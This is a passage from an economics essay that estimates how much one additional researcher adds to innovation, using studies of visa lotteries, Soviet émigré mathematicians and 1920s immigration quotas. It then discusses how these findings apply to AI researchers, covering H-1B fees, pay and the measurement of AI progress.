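| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The quarter of mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' published about a fifth less than predicted. The émigrés' papers filled part of the gap, leaving the total slightly below the prediction, by an amount that could easily be chance. By these estimates, the arrival of 336 excellent mathematicians did not increase the country's output of papers.

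But the predictions are not very good. They were 28 per cent too low for the Americans whom the Soviets affected least, which suggests that other things were also changing in the 1990s. A second calculation, using data up to 2008, put the Americans' loss at 149 papers a year and the émigrés' output at 433, a net gain of 284. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 40 papers to a gain of about 610, so it includes both no gain and a gain of all 433 émigré papers.

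### Why newcomers can help or displace

A newcomer changes a field's output in three ways:

change in output = newcomer's own output + gains to others from new ideas − output of people who lose their places

Suppose a department of ten mathematicians hires another, who writes three papers a year and whose ideas help each colleague write 0.1 more. If the department creates a new post, its output rises by four papers a year. If it has only ten posts and must dismiss someone who wrote two papers a year, its output rises by 1.9. If the journals have no spare pages, the number of published papers doesn't rise.

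American mathematics in the 1990s was close to the case with ten posts. Doctorate-granting departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell at the 82 leading institutions. Harvard's mathematics chair and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused. Overlap with the Soviets' research sharply raised the chance that an American mathematician would stop publishing, mainly in the first ten years of a career. American chemistry had more room because companies as well as universities could hire researchers. Any fixed supply of something researchers need, such as laboratory benches or computing power, could have the same effect as fixed posts.

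The two studies also measured output differently, one with patents and the other with papers. The patent office can grant a patent on every invention that qualifies, but journals accept a limited number of papers, so the count of papers may stay flat even if the mathematics gets better. Borjas and Doran checked this with citations. They estimated that total citations rose by about 1,400 a year, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Citations may also have a limit, because readers have only so much time.

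Borjas and Doran's count of papers also covers only the émigrés and the Americans who had published before 1990, so it omits any students whom the Soviets' ideas drew into mathematics. In chemistry the established inventors didn't gain either, and the whole increase came from new people. The evidence on mathematics students is mixed. Those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but they were only about 3 per cent of students, and the students of Americans who had worked in Soviet-style fields published less. Borjas and Doran calculate that the average student published slightly less because of the influx.

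Some evidence suggests that the newcomers' ideas helped the people who worked with them. Among Americans with the most overlap, those who never wrote a paper with an émigré produced about 19 per cent fewer highly cited papers after 1992, while those who wrote one had no such fall. This evidence is weak, because the émigrés probably chose to work with stronger mathematicians.

Borjas and Doran tried to separate competition for jobs from competition for journal pages by repeating the analysis in 26 countries. Established mathematicians generally lost more in countries that took in more émigrés, and in countries whose mathematicians published more in international journals. But India received eight émigrés and its loss was nearly as large as the American one, while Israel received 122, equal to 12 per cent of its mathematicians, and its estimated loss was smaller and not statistically significant.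 So both kinds of competition probably mattered, but it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

### Scientists who never came

In 1921 and 1924 Congress passed quota laws that cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe by about 90 per cent, according to Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025). The 1924 law exempted professors and students, but many still stayed away. In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) used a directory of more than 80,000 American scientists to estimate that by 1956 the country had 1,164 fewer scientists from those regions than it would have had without the quotas, including 568 fewer physical scientists.

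The estimate assumes that arrivals from southern and eastern Europe would have kept pace with those from the north and west. Refugees from Hitler increased northern and western arrivals in the 1930s, which would tend to raise the estimate.

To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues used keywords from publications to sort the physical sciences into 646 fields. Scientists in southern and eastern Europe had been active in 332 of these before the quotas. After 1924, American scientists patented 29 per cent less in those fields, relative to the other 314. The gap was 51 per cent in fields where at least half the scientists had been in southern and eastern Europe. Canada had no such quotas, and Canadian scientists' patents didn't fall in the same fields, so the American decline wasn't simply due to those fields having fewer inventions left to make.

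"Less" here means slower growth. Patents rose from 165 to 847 a year in the affected fields and from 188 to 1,784 in the others. The early numbers are small partly because the directory dates from 1956 and leaves out most people whose careers had ended by then. Before the quotas, the average affected field had one patent every two years, so the main estimate has the same problem with zeros as the visa studies. Moser and colleagues also found a fall with a Poisson regression, which avoids this problem.

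Little of the loss came from the missing scientists' own work. Of about 21,700 missing patents, the absent physical scientists would have obtained about 1,300 themselves, and US-born scientists account for nearly all the rest. Each missing scientist therefore represents about two lost patents of their own and 36 by other people.

The mechanism is plausible. When the United States refused the Hungarian-born mathematician Paul Erdős a re-entry visa in 1954, American scientists' share of his new co-authors fell from 60 to 24 per cent. But 36 to two is a very large ratio, and part of it may have another cause. Doran and Yoon (2020), in *Immigration and Invention*, found that inventors also applied for fewer patents in cities and industries that lost *low-skilled* immigrants because of the quotas, perhaps because inventing is most profitable where production is large. If those industries drew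 on the same fields of science, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of losing factory workers to the loss of scientists.

Cornejo-Costas and Morrison studied the same laws using historical patents by county and technology. They found that patenting fell sharply where the quotas had the most effect, including for breakthrough inventions. This supports the direction of the result but doesn't separate the two causes either. Arkolakis, Lee and Peters (2026), in *Immigration, Innovation, and the Geography of Growth*, estimate with a model that income per head across the economy would have been 1.7 per cent higher by 2000 without the 1920s restrictions.

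### Dismissals and sudden deaths

Fabian Waldinger, one of the economists who studied the émigré chemists, also studied how the Nazi dismissals affected the German universities the scientists left, in a series of papers that Moser and colleagues summarise. In chemistry, physics and mathematics, professors who kept their posts published about as much as before, despite losing some very distinguished colleagues. Doctoral students in mathematics did worse. Departments that had lost people also declined for a long time, because the scientists they hired afterwards were not as good. A university that loses a professor usually fills the chair, so its lasting loss is the difference between the person who left and the replacement, in addition to the loss to students.

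One possible reason colleagues do not suffer is that professors in the same department often work on different things. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) looked instead at co-authors, wherever they worked. It compared the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who lived. After the death, the star's co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted.

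Each star had 47 co-authors on average, so a loss spread evenly among them would equal the output of two to four co-authors. The loss was larger for co-authors who worked on topics closer to the star's, and for co-authors of more highly cited stars. It was no larger for co-authors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

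A field can gain when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), followed the narrow research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died, and compared them with areas whose leading scientists lived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, but people who had never worked with the dead scientists published considerably more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

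Outsiders apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars rarely seem to have blocked them by controlling money or journals. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's old collaborators held positions of influence. Intellectual leadership can therefore be a scarce position too, even when nobody counts it as a job. An estimate based only on co-authors would miss the outsiders and treat the star's death as a pure loss. However, these areas are small and specialised, and the result may not apply to a field that depends on very large teams.

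Bernstein and co-authors also used premature deaths to study inventors, and found that collaborators lost more when an immigrant inventor died than when a US-born one did. *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026), presented to Congress, cites their estimate that immigrants account for 32 per cent of US innovation since 1976. That figure describes the total contribution of everyone who came. It doesn't measure the value of admitting one more inventor, who might be less productive than those already there or might take a post that someone else would have filled.

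### A few people produce most of the work

All these averages hide large differences between people. Between 1978 and 1991 the average American mathematician in Borjas and Doran's data published 6.7 papers, the median published three, and the most prolific published 232. The less productive half therefore wrote at most 22 per cent of the papers. Citations were more unequal, with an average of 110 and a median of 20, so the less-cited half received at most 9 per cent of them. Patents were also unequal, as about three quarters of the US inventors already working in the chemists' fields before 1933 had only one patent, and half of the 26 émigrés had no US patents.

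The average effect of losing one researcher can mislead when a few people produce much of a field's output. Imagine a field of 100 people in which one writes 100 papers, nine write ten each and 90 write one each, for a total of 280. Losing the most prolific person cuts output by 36 per cent, losing one of the nine cuts it by about 4 per cent, and losing one of the 90 cuts it by less than half a per cent. A study that estimates the average effect of removing one researcher would get 1 per cent, which isn't the effect of losing any of them.

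The field's next hire will usually resemble the 90 more than the one, unless the employer can recognise the best people in advance. If it can, it has probably hired them already, and the marginal researcher is then worth less than the average. But a border that keeps good people out changes this. The Soviet émigrés were not marginal in that sense, because politics had excluded them, and once they arrived the median émigré published 21 papers between 1992 and 2008, compared with one for the median American. (The American figure is low partly because many in the sample had retired.)

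An average effect can also be a poor guide to the effect on a field's best work. Among the Americans who overlapped most with the Soviets, the number of papers in the top 10 per cent by citations fell by about 18 per cent after 1992. The estimate for the top 1 per cent is a fall of 11 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 25 per cent to a rise of 5 per cent. Papers in the top 1 per cent are so rare that even a sample of almost 30,000 mathematicians is too small to show whether the influx changed how many established Americans wrote.

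## How much does one more worker add when the estimates are put on one scale?

The studies so far report their results per standard deviation of luck, per chance win, per point of exposure and per percentage point of population. To compare them, we can convert each one to an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in output ÷ percentage change in research staff

At an elasticity of one, a new worker adds as much as the average colleague, and below one, the new worker adds less. Most of the difficulty in estimating the elasticity is in its denominator, the percentage change in staff, because the studies usually measured patents better than they measured staff.

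### The sum for the start-ups

In the start-up study, a rise of one standard deviation in the win rate went with about 5.8 per cent more patents. The standard deviation is 0.44, so moving from losing every application to winning every one (a full win) brings

5.8% ÷ 0.44 = 13% more patents

Dimmock and colleagues also counted patents relative to the average for their technology and year. The estimate on this measure is 0.06 instead of 0.11, but the average firm has only 0.9 of these adjusted patents, so it also works out at about 13 per cent.

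The effect per visa depends on how many workers a full win brings. The average start-up applied for 2.5, but that figure is too high here because luck moves the win rate most at firms with a single application, so those firms count for more in the estimate. If each firm's weight is proportional to how much luck can move its win rate, the relevant number of visas is one divided by the average of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of applications. With 58 per cent of the observations at one application and at least 17 per cent at two, that is roughly 1.4. The implied effect is about 0.08 per visa, close to the 0.09 estimated for firms that applied for one worker.

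The study has no headcounts, so take a team of 20 technical staff as an illustration. Then 1.4 more people is a rise of 7 per cent, and

13% ÷ 7% = 1.9

The 95 per cent interval for the patent effect gives elasticities from about 0.4 to 3.3. The estimate also rises in proportion to the assumed team size, from 0.9 with 10 technical staff to 3.7 with 40.

All of this assumes that each visa adds one person, but Mahajan and colleagues found that each win in the 2007 lottery added only about 0.3 of an immigrant graduate. The table gives the elasticity for the team of 20 using both figures.

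| Visas in a full win | Each visa adds one person | Each visa adds 0.3 of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median start-up) | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 1.4 (weighted as above) | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 2.5 (the average start-up) | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The right-hand column is probably too high for start-ups. At firms with up to ten staff, each lottery win added about 0.64 graduates, counting both immigrants and natives. Using that figure would change the middle row to 2.9.

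It also treats the firm's first choice and its replacement as equally good. Suppose seven out of ten losing firms found a substitute, but the substitute was half as inventive. Each visa would then add 0.3 of a person from firms that would have found no substitute, plus 0.7 × 0.5 from firms that got a better hire, or 0.65 in all. The elasticity would again be about 2.9.

### Why the answer is above one

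An elasticity of 1.9 would mean that the newcomer was nearly twice as productive as the people already there. That is possible, since a firm sponsors a visa for someone it particularly wants. But I think the visa more likely changed other things as well.

Winning may also add workers indirectly, by helping a firm raise money. A full win raised the chance of a new funding round by about 5 percentage points after one year and 10 points after three. It also raised the chance of funding from a highly reputable venture capital firm by 8 points, on an average of 24 per cent. If each extra round paid for ten engineers, the average winner would gain one more engineer after three years. Its headcount would then rise by 2.4 people, or 12 per cent, instead of 1.4 people, and the elasticity would fall to 1.1. This slightly overstates the correction, because the engineers would arrive partway through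 the three years.

Firm survival matters less. Firms whose applications all won in the 2007 lottery were 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay open, and closed firms don't apply for patents. But if the firms that stayed open because of the lottery patented like the rest, survival would explain only about a fifth of the 13 per cent.

The Poisson estimate for the same start-ups is 68 per cent more patents for a full win, which would give an elasticity of nearly 10. One engineer could not plausibly produce that increase alone, so either the estimate is too high or the visa led the start-up to expand by much more than one worker.

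### The sum for the null result

Doran and colleagues put the upper limit for firms with ten or fewer employees at 0.47 per cent more patents per visa. With one more person on a team of 20, the same sum gives

0.47% ÷ 5% = 0.09

If the visa added only 0.3 of a person, the answer would be 0.3. Either figure would suggest that extra staff add very little.

But the 0.47 isn't a true percentage, and the interval for actual patents runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent. The team was also much smaller than 20, since the median firm had six employees. One more worker therefore increases staff by 17 per cent, which puts the elasticity anywhere between -1.2 and 1.4. If each visa added 0.3 of a worker, the upper limit would be 4.6.

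The study's negative binomial regression gives less support to optimistic estimates. Its upper limit is probably about 9 per cent, so the elasticity can't be much above 0.5.

Both calculations have a deeper problem. By the study's own employment estimates, a winning firm ended up with half an employee fewer than a losing one, so the change in staff is negative and dividing by it gives no useful result.

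### The estimates side by side

The table puts the main results on the same scale, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets where the data allow one.

| Study | Who was added | Outcome | Reported effect | Effect per extra worker | Implied elasticity | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmock and colleagues | Visa workers at funded start-ups | Patents over three years | 5.8% per standard deviation of luck | About 9% more patents at the firm | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), for a team of 20 | Replacements at losing firms; extra funding |
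| Doran and colleagues | Visa workers at firms of ten or fewer | Patents per year | No clear change | -21% to +23% | About 0.1 (-1.2 to 1.4) | Winners didn't end up with more staff |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Visa workers at all kinds of firm | Sales | Sales per worker up 1.9%, not significant | Sales rise roughly in step with staff | About 1, for all staff | Firms that closed; inventions |
| Kerr and Lincoln | Visa holders in US cities | Patents | 0.3% to 0.7% for 10% more visa holders | Research staff up 0.3% to 0.6% | About 1 | Growth the cities would have had anyway |
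| Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle | Immigrant graduates in US states | Patents per head | 9% to 18% per percentage point of population | 1.5 to 3 times the newcomers' own patents | 1.5 to 3 | Inventors who moved between states |
| Abramitzky and colleagues | Visa workers in exposed industries | Patents of listed companies | -9% for eight more per 100 research staff | About -1% for one more per 100 | -1.1 (-3.1 to 1.4) | Private companies; unpatented software |
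| Borjas and Doran | 336 Soviet mathematicians | Papers per year | 284 more (-40 to 610) | 0.8 of a paper a year | 0.7 (-0.1 to 1.4) | New entrants to the field; quality |
| Moser, Voena and Waldinger | Émigré chemists | Patents by US inventors | 31% more in their fields | About 75 a year per refugee traced | Unknown, as staff numbers are missing | Refugees the study didn't trace |
| Moser, Parsa and San | Scientists kept out by quotas | Patents by American scientists | 29% fewer in affected fields | 38 patents lost per missing scientist | Above 2 | The loss of low-skilled workers |

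For the states, the elasticity is 9 to 18 per cent divided by about 6 per cent. The 6 per cent is the gain that the formula in the fourth section gives if the newcomers invent but help nobody else, so it is a fair measure of how much inventive labour was added.

The émigré mathematicians published far more than the average American mathematician, so a simple headcount would be misleading. Weighting each person by their papers corrects for this. The increase in staff is then the émigrés' own 433 papers a year, and the increase in output is the net gain of 284. Both are measured against the same total, so the elasticity is 284 ÷ 433, or about 0.7.

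If the elasticity were one, the affected fields would have to have lost about 29 per cent of their scientists under the quotas. The whole country was missing only 1,164 scientists, in a directory of more than 80,000. Even if all of them had belonged to fields that employed just a tenth of American scientists, those fields would have lost only about 13 per cent of their staff. So the elasticity must be above 2, unless something else also reduced invention in those fields.

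### Three tests of a talent bottleneck

Companies often say that they are short of talent, which could mean only that they would like cheaper staff. A talent bottleneck, as I use the term here, has to pass three tests:

- Substitutes: a firm that loses the worker cannot find a good replacement.
- Output: the firm produces more when the worker arrives.
- Pay: the worker is worth more to the firm than the salary.

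Each test can mislead if used alone. A worker may be worth more than the salary because it is hard to change jobs. Doran and colleagues point out that a visa worker who did so went to the back of the queue for permanent residence and, in the years they studied, had to wait several months for approval of the new employer's application. But they also cite a study of one multinational technology company where 22 per cent of H-1B workers left for another firm. The pay test is therefore convincing only when the firm also fails to find a substitute.

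Start-ups come closest to passing the tests. The output test gives the clearest result, with 13 per cent more patents for a full win. The evidence on whether losing firms hire substitutes is split, but firms with up to ten staff ended up about one worker larger per win in the 2007 lottery, so many losers evidently left the job empty.

The average salary on offer was $85,100, so 1.4 workers cost about $360,000 over three years. A full win raised the chance of a stock-market listing or a sale for at least $25 million by about 3 percentage points over the same period. If each extra exit was worth only $25 million, the average gain was $750,000 per winner, about twice the salaries. This rough calculation is consistent with a worker being worth more than the pay, but it is fragile. The exit estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a start-up that hasn't been sold still has some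 value, so the gain from an exit is less than the full price.

Winning a visa lottery made no visible difference to employment at firms with 100 or more staff. Mahajan and colleagues cite interviews with 34 employers, some of whom said they found skilled workers in other, sometimes more expensive, ways when visas ran short. For large firms, losing a lottery seems to raise the cost of hiring more than it reduces the number of researchers.

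The output test is almost impossible to run on large companies because the effect of one more researcher is too small to detect. At a company with 1,000 researchers, an elasticity of one means that one more researcher raises patents by 0.1 per cent. Doran and colleagues' interval for firms with more than 30 employees, read as percentages, runs from a fall of about 7 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent.

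Their comparison for the fiscal 2008 lottery gives a much narrower interval, with an upper limit of 0.019 per cent, which would put the elasticity below 0.2 at such a company. That limit isn't reliable. At a firm with 150 petitions, luck typically changes the number of wins by about six, but in the earlier example miscounted petitions made such a firm look 40 visas short. If errors of that size were typical, they would shrink the estimate and its interval about fortyfold, and the true upper limit would be an elasticity of around 8.

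The Indian software company that Clemens studied charged clients about $75,000 a year more for a programmer on site and paid the programmer about $58,000 more. The remaining $17,000 or so, before travel and office costs, is too little to suggest much of a bottleneck.

A researcher on a team at the frontier of a field can be a bottleneck for the field and still look like an ordinary hire to the employer. German universities that lost leading scientists replaced them with weaker ones, so there was no good substitute. The American chemists' patents suggest that output rose a lot where the émigrés went, but most of that gain went to inventors at other employers, and an employer has little reason to pay for it.

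The Soviet mathematicians did worse on the output test, because the scarce thing in American mathematics was jobs.

### Which disagreements survive

On one scale, the disagreement over patents at small firms mostly disappears. The start-up elasticities run from 0.4 to 3.3 and the cap-day ones from -1.2 to 1.4, so anything between 0.4 and 1.4 fits both. The headline results differ largely because the studies use different units and cover different kinds of firm. The working paper *Skilled Immigration and Firm-Level Innovation* also found no significant rise in patents when it compared firms that had applied for the same number of lottery visas but won different numbers. It found that most visas go to industries, occupations and firms where patenting is low, as one would expect if the null results mainly reflect which firms apply.

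The city and industry studies are also compatible, but only because the industry study's interval is very wide. Their point estimates still have opposite signs. We also can't tell whether the cities would have grown anyway by doing the arithmetic more carefully.

Part of the industry result may not belong on this scale. That study's abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of H-1B immigration* (2026), attributes the income gains to "better task execution rather than patentable invention". If that is right, an elasticity based on patents would miss most of what these workers did.

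The spillovers also remain unresolved because they differ in sign, which converting the estimates to one scale can't change. Outsiders gained greatly from the chemists, while established Americans lost because of the mathematicians.

The most troublesome disagreement is about how many workers a lottery win adds. For the smallest firms in the same 2007 lottery, one study found 0.2 and the other found 1.0. Using 0.2 instead of 1.0 would multiply every elasticity by five, raising the start-up figure from 1.9 to about 9.

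## How closely do AI researchers resemble the workers in these studies?

An elasticity estimated from visa lotteries describes the people who entered them, few of whom did anything like AI research. In the mid-2000s, most were programmers and analysts, often on modest pay, though Doran and colleagues mention jobs ranging from research to support call centre work. People with advanced degrees from US universities did a wider mix of jobs but filled less than a quarter of the capped places.

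AI workers' share of the visas has grown since then but is still small. He and Eckhardt, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, estimate that AI workers made up 1.12 per cent of H-1B approvals in fiscal 2024, or nearly a thousand people. Their average wage was $150,000, 37 per cent above the average for all H-1B holders.

Those AI workers are too small a group to affect the average much. If each of them produced ten times as much as any other visa worker, the average for all visa workers would be only about 10 per cent higher than if they produced the same amount as everyone else. Lottery studies can't detect a difference that small, so even a flawless study of the 2024 lottery would leave the value of an AI researcher almost unknown.

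The 1.12 per cent is a rough figure. He and Eckhardt counted 811 people whose job titles on the visa forms were related to AI, then added 232 who had technical jobs at small companies focused on AI. This method misses university researchers and people who train models at large companies under the title "software engineer", and it includes people at small AI companies who do no research.

He and Eckhardt also estimate that H-1B workers make up 4.3 per cent of the country's AI workforce, assuming that each stays for six years. Estimates of the number of AI jobs range from about 50,000 to 200,000. Since their estimate is near 100,000, the true share could be anywhere from about half to about twice as high.

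### Ways round the lottery

A well-known researcher rarely needs to enter the visa lottery. The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability" in their field, has no annual cap and lasts up to three years at first. The employer has to provide evidence of that ability, such as prizes, widely cited papers or unusually high pay. People who meet a similar standard can also apply for a green card, which gives permanent residence, without an employer. Another category of green card is for outstanding professors and researchers whose employer applies for them.

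Green cards have annual limits, including limits by country of birth, so applicants from India and China can wait for years. That matters in AI because about a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025).

A company normally has to enter the lottery to hire an H-1B worker from a university, because universities are exempt from the cap. It doesn't have to enter to hire someone who already got a visa through the lottery at another firm. An international company can also employ a researcher in London for a year and then transfer them to the United States on an L-1 visa. Few firms in the early lotteries could have made such a transfer, since only 11 per cent of the entrants in Doran and colleagues' data were multinationals.

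Recent foreign graduates have more chances in the H-1B lottery than they used to. In 2006 a foreign student could work for only 12 months after finishing a degree. Since 2016, science and engineering graduates have been able to work for up to three years, long enough to enter three lotteries. With a one-in-three chance each spring, a graduate would lose all three about 30 per cent of the time. Now that selection favours higher wages, someone with an offer at the top wage level would lose all three only about 6 per cent of the time. The extra chances help AI companies in particular, because nearly four out of five new H-1B holders in AI studied in the United States, compared with 52 per cent of all new holders.

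A leading laboratory that loses a visa lottery can often keep the researcher anyway, so a study of its entries would find almost no effect of winning.

The lottery still turns away many AI workers. In a simulation by He and Eckhardt, the 2024 visas went to the best-paid applicants, and the number of AI workers selected rose to 3,330. If that is right, more than 2,000 AI workers lost the real lottery, though the number of distinct people was probably smaller because many of that year's entries were duplicates. Those who lost were probably younger workers without the record needed for an O-1 visa, or employees of start-ups with no foreign office.

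Established researchers have trouble with visas too. Kraus quotes one who in 2019 called collaborators' visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". The complaint concerns delays and travel limits as much as refusals, and a comparison of lottery winners and losers would not capture it.

### Which companies are applying

AI companies have been sponsoring more H-1B workers while most of the largest technology companies have cut back. Business Insider counted the companies' Labor Department applications, Business Today reports. Between the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at the chipmaker Nvidia. They fell by 3 per cent at Meta, 20 per cent at Microsoft, 30 per cent at Amazon and 64 per cent at Google.

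These are applications, not visas, and the two AI companies started from very low numbers. Most of the 122 applications from Anthropic and OpenAI were probably for people who didn't need to win the lottery, such as H-1B workers moving from another company. Employers usually file for lottery winners after the selection, and USCIS finished that year's selection on 31 March 2026, the last day of the quarter.

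A company can apply for fewer visas without employing fewer engineers. Google's owner, Alphabet, has been moving to expand its operations in India, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). That fits the earlier evidence that companies move skilled jobs abroad when visas are hard to get.

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. He said companies were using the programme to replace Americans with lower-paid, less skilled workers. The order didn't apply to renewals or to people already in the country on student visas, and few employers paid the fee (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

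Twenty states sued, and on 8 June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled in their favour, finding that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In a separate case, a California judge threw out the policies for collecting the fee because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). In July an appeals court in Boston refused to put Sorokin's ruling on hold.

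In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) then proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for people with US advanced degrees. The proposed rule relies on a law that lets the department recover the costs of running the immigration system, whereas the first order relied on the president's power to restrict entry to the country.

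On 18 September, Trump also extended the original order for a year in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), although the courts were still blocking it. The extension runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Reuters reported at the time that the government and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had lost its own challenge to the fee, each had an appeal in progress.

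The proposed rule would affect AI companies more than the first order did, because it has no general exemption for students, and most AI workers on these visas studied in the United States. But AI companies could afford the fee more easily than most employers. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $34,000 a year, which is 23 per cent of the average wage of an H-1B worker in AI and 31 per cent of the average for all H-1B workers. It is trivial for a top AI company, and a recruiter quoted by Business Today called the earlier fee "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher".

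A fee this large would also change what future lotteries can measure, by driving out employers who want cheap labour. Large IT outsourcing firms have already cut their registrations by 92 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, though the wage weighting may explain much of that. The remaining applicants are probably more like AI workers than the 2006 applicants were, so results from future lotteries would be more relevant to AI. But if registrations fell by about another 60 per cent from the roughly 212,000 of 2026, there would be enough visas for everyone and no lottery to study.

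### What the pay of AI researchers measures

The start-ups in the lotteries Dimmock and colleagues studied offered an average salary of $85,100. Anthropic's staff cost the company over $100,000 per person *per month*, or more than $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). This figure is an average over all employees, not just researchers. It is hard to compare with the $150,000 for AI workers on H-1B visas, because the wage on a visa form normally leaves out company shares, which are a large part of pay at AI companies.

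Offers to the most sought-after researchers are far higher. Kraus describes pay packages of more than $100 million and a reported attempt by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to recruit one researcher with a package potentially worth more than $1 billion over six years.

These sums show what a researcher is worth to an employer, which can differ greatly from what the researcher adds to the field. Suppose laboratory A hires a researcher from laboratory B, and the researcher's new ideas are worth $3 million a year at either place. The researcher also knows which of B's training methods failed, saving A $20 million in experiments. B's next model comes out late, and A gains $10 million from customers who would have gone to B.

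The field has the same number of researchers as before, even though A would pay up to $33 million for the first year. The field gains something because A can use the saved computing power for other experiments, but the $10 million is only a transfer from B to A. If the researcher's departure breaks up a productive team at B, the field may end up worse off.

Pay also depends on the resources a researcher works with. Someone who can make training 1 per cent more efficient saves $1 million on a budget of $100 million and $100 million on a budget of $10 billion. A researcher's pay can therefore rise a hundredfold even if their ideas are no better. When much of the pay is in shares, its value also depends on what investors expect of the whole company.

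Pay can also understate a researcher's value, because companies don't pay for benefits that go to their rivals. Eight researchers at Google, six of them born outside the United States, introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. Their salaries can't have reflected what the design was worth to OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else who used it.

Very high pay doesn't show that AI researchers pass the pay test for a talent bottleneck, because when several rich companies bid for the same person, the salary rises towards what the person is worth. But the bidding is good evidence that they pass the substitutes test, since a company would hardly offer nine figures if the next candidate were nearly as good. These offers go to a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred people, and are weak evidence about the next thousand.

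### Why patents miss most AI research

Nearly all the innovation results from the lotteries are patent counts, which would miss most of the output of AI research. US courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical methods, so many improvements to training are hard to patent. Keeping a method secret is also often safer, because a patent requires the company to publish it, and a rival could then use it in a private training run without the owner finding out.

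Patents also take a long time to be approved, and an AI method can be out of date by then. Patent counts also weight every patent equally. Google's patent on the Transformer would add one to its total, the same as a patent on a minor change to a search page.

Counting papers would work better for universities, but companies leave much of their best work unpublished. It is also hard to decide which papers to count. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a 2019 Stanford workshop where researchers disagreed about what belongs to the field of AI and discussed how to separate papers with new ideas from papers that extend existing methods.

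A more direct measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score last year, and a new method needs only 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. This measure counts both secret and published ideas. It also separates better methods from bigger budgets, which simply comparing models doesn't do, because a laboratory can improve its model by spending more on the same methods.

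The measure also has problems. Developers can tune a method to one test without making it better in general. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers abandon tests once they become too easy, so progress is hard to track over long periods. They also note that differences in training data and processing make published results hard to compare. A company could avoid some of these problems by using its own records, because it can train small models repeatedly under the same conditions. Capability tests on finished models are still necessary, since some advances let a model do new things rather than only making the old ones cheaper.

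Even with a good measure, an experiment would have to be very large. Suppose a company gave one extra researcher to randomly chosen teams of ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, those teams would make 5 per cent more progress than the others. Research results vary a lot, so suppose the standard deviation between teams is half the average. A standard rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference gives

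16 × (50 ÷ 5)² = 1,600 teams in each group

No AI company has anything like 3,200 research teams. Comparing each team with its own past would reduce the number, but probably not enough.

### Evidence from AI researchers who changed jobs

A few studies have examined AI talent directly, and the best known is about professors who left universities for companies. At the Stanford workshop, the economist Zhao Jin reported that these moves had grown exponentially since 2010 and argued that they would reduce the number of future AI entrepreneurs.

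Jin and Michael Gofman developed the work into *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), which covers AI professors' departures from US universities between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. Doctoral students in German mathematics suffered in a similar way after the Nazi dismissals.

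Professors don't leave at random, though. A company may recruit professors from the universities whose students it also wants to hire, and students with generous job offers have less reason to start businesses. Gofman and Jin tested for local shocks of this kind and concluded that they probably don't explain the results. The larger limitation here is that the study measures what the university lost, but not what the company gained by hiring the professor. Start-ups founded by former students are also a poor measure of research at either the university or the company.

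*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) compared the citations of AI researchers who moved to industry with those of similar researchers who stayed in universities. The movers' citations rose at first, but the advantage shrank the longer they stayed in industry. The decline may mean only that companies publish less of their work, so it doesn't show whether the researchers became less productive.

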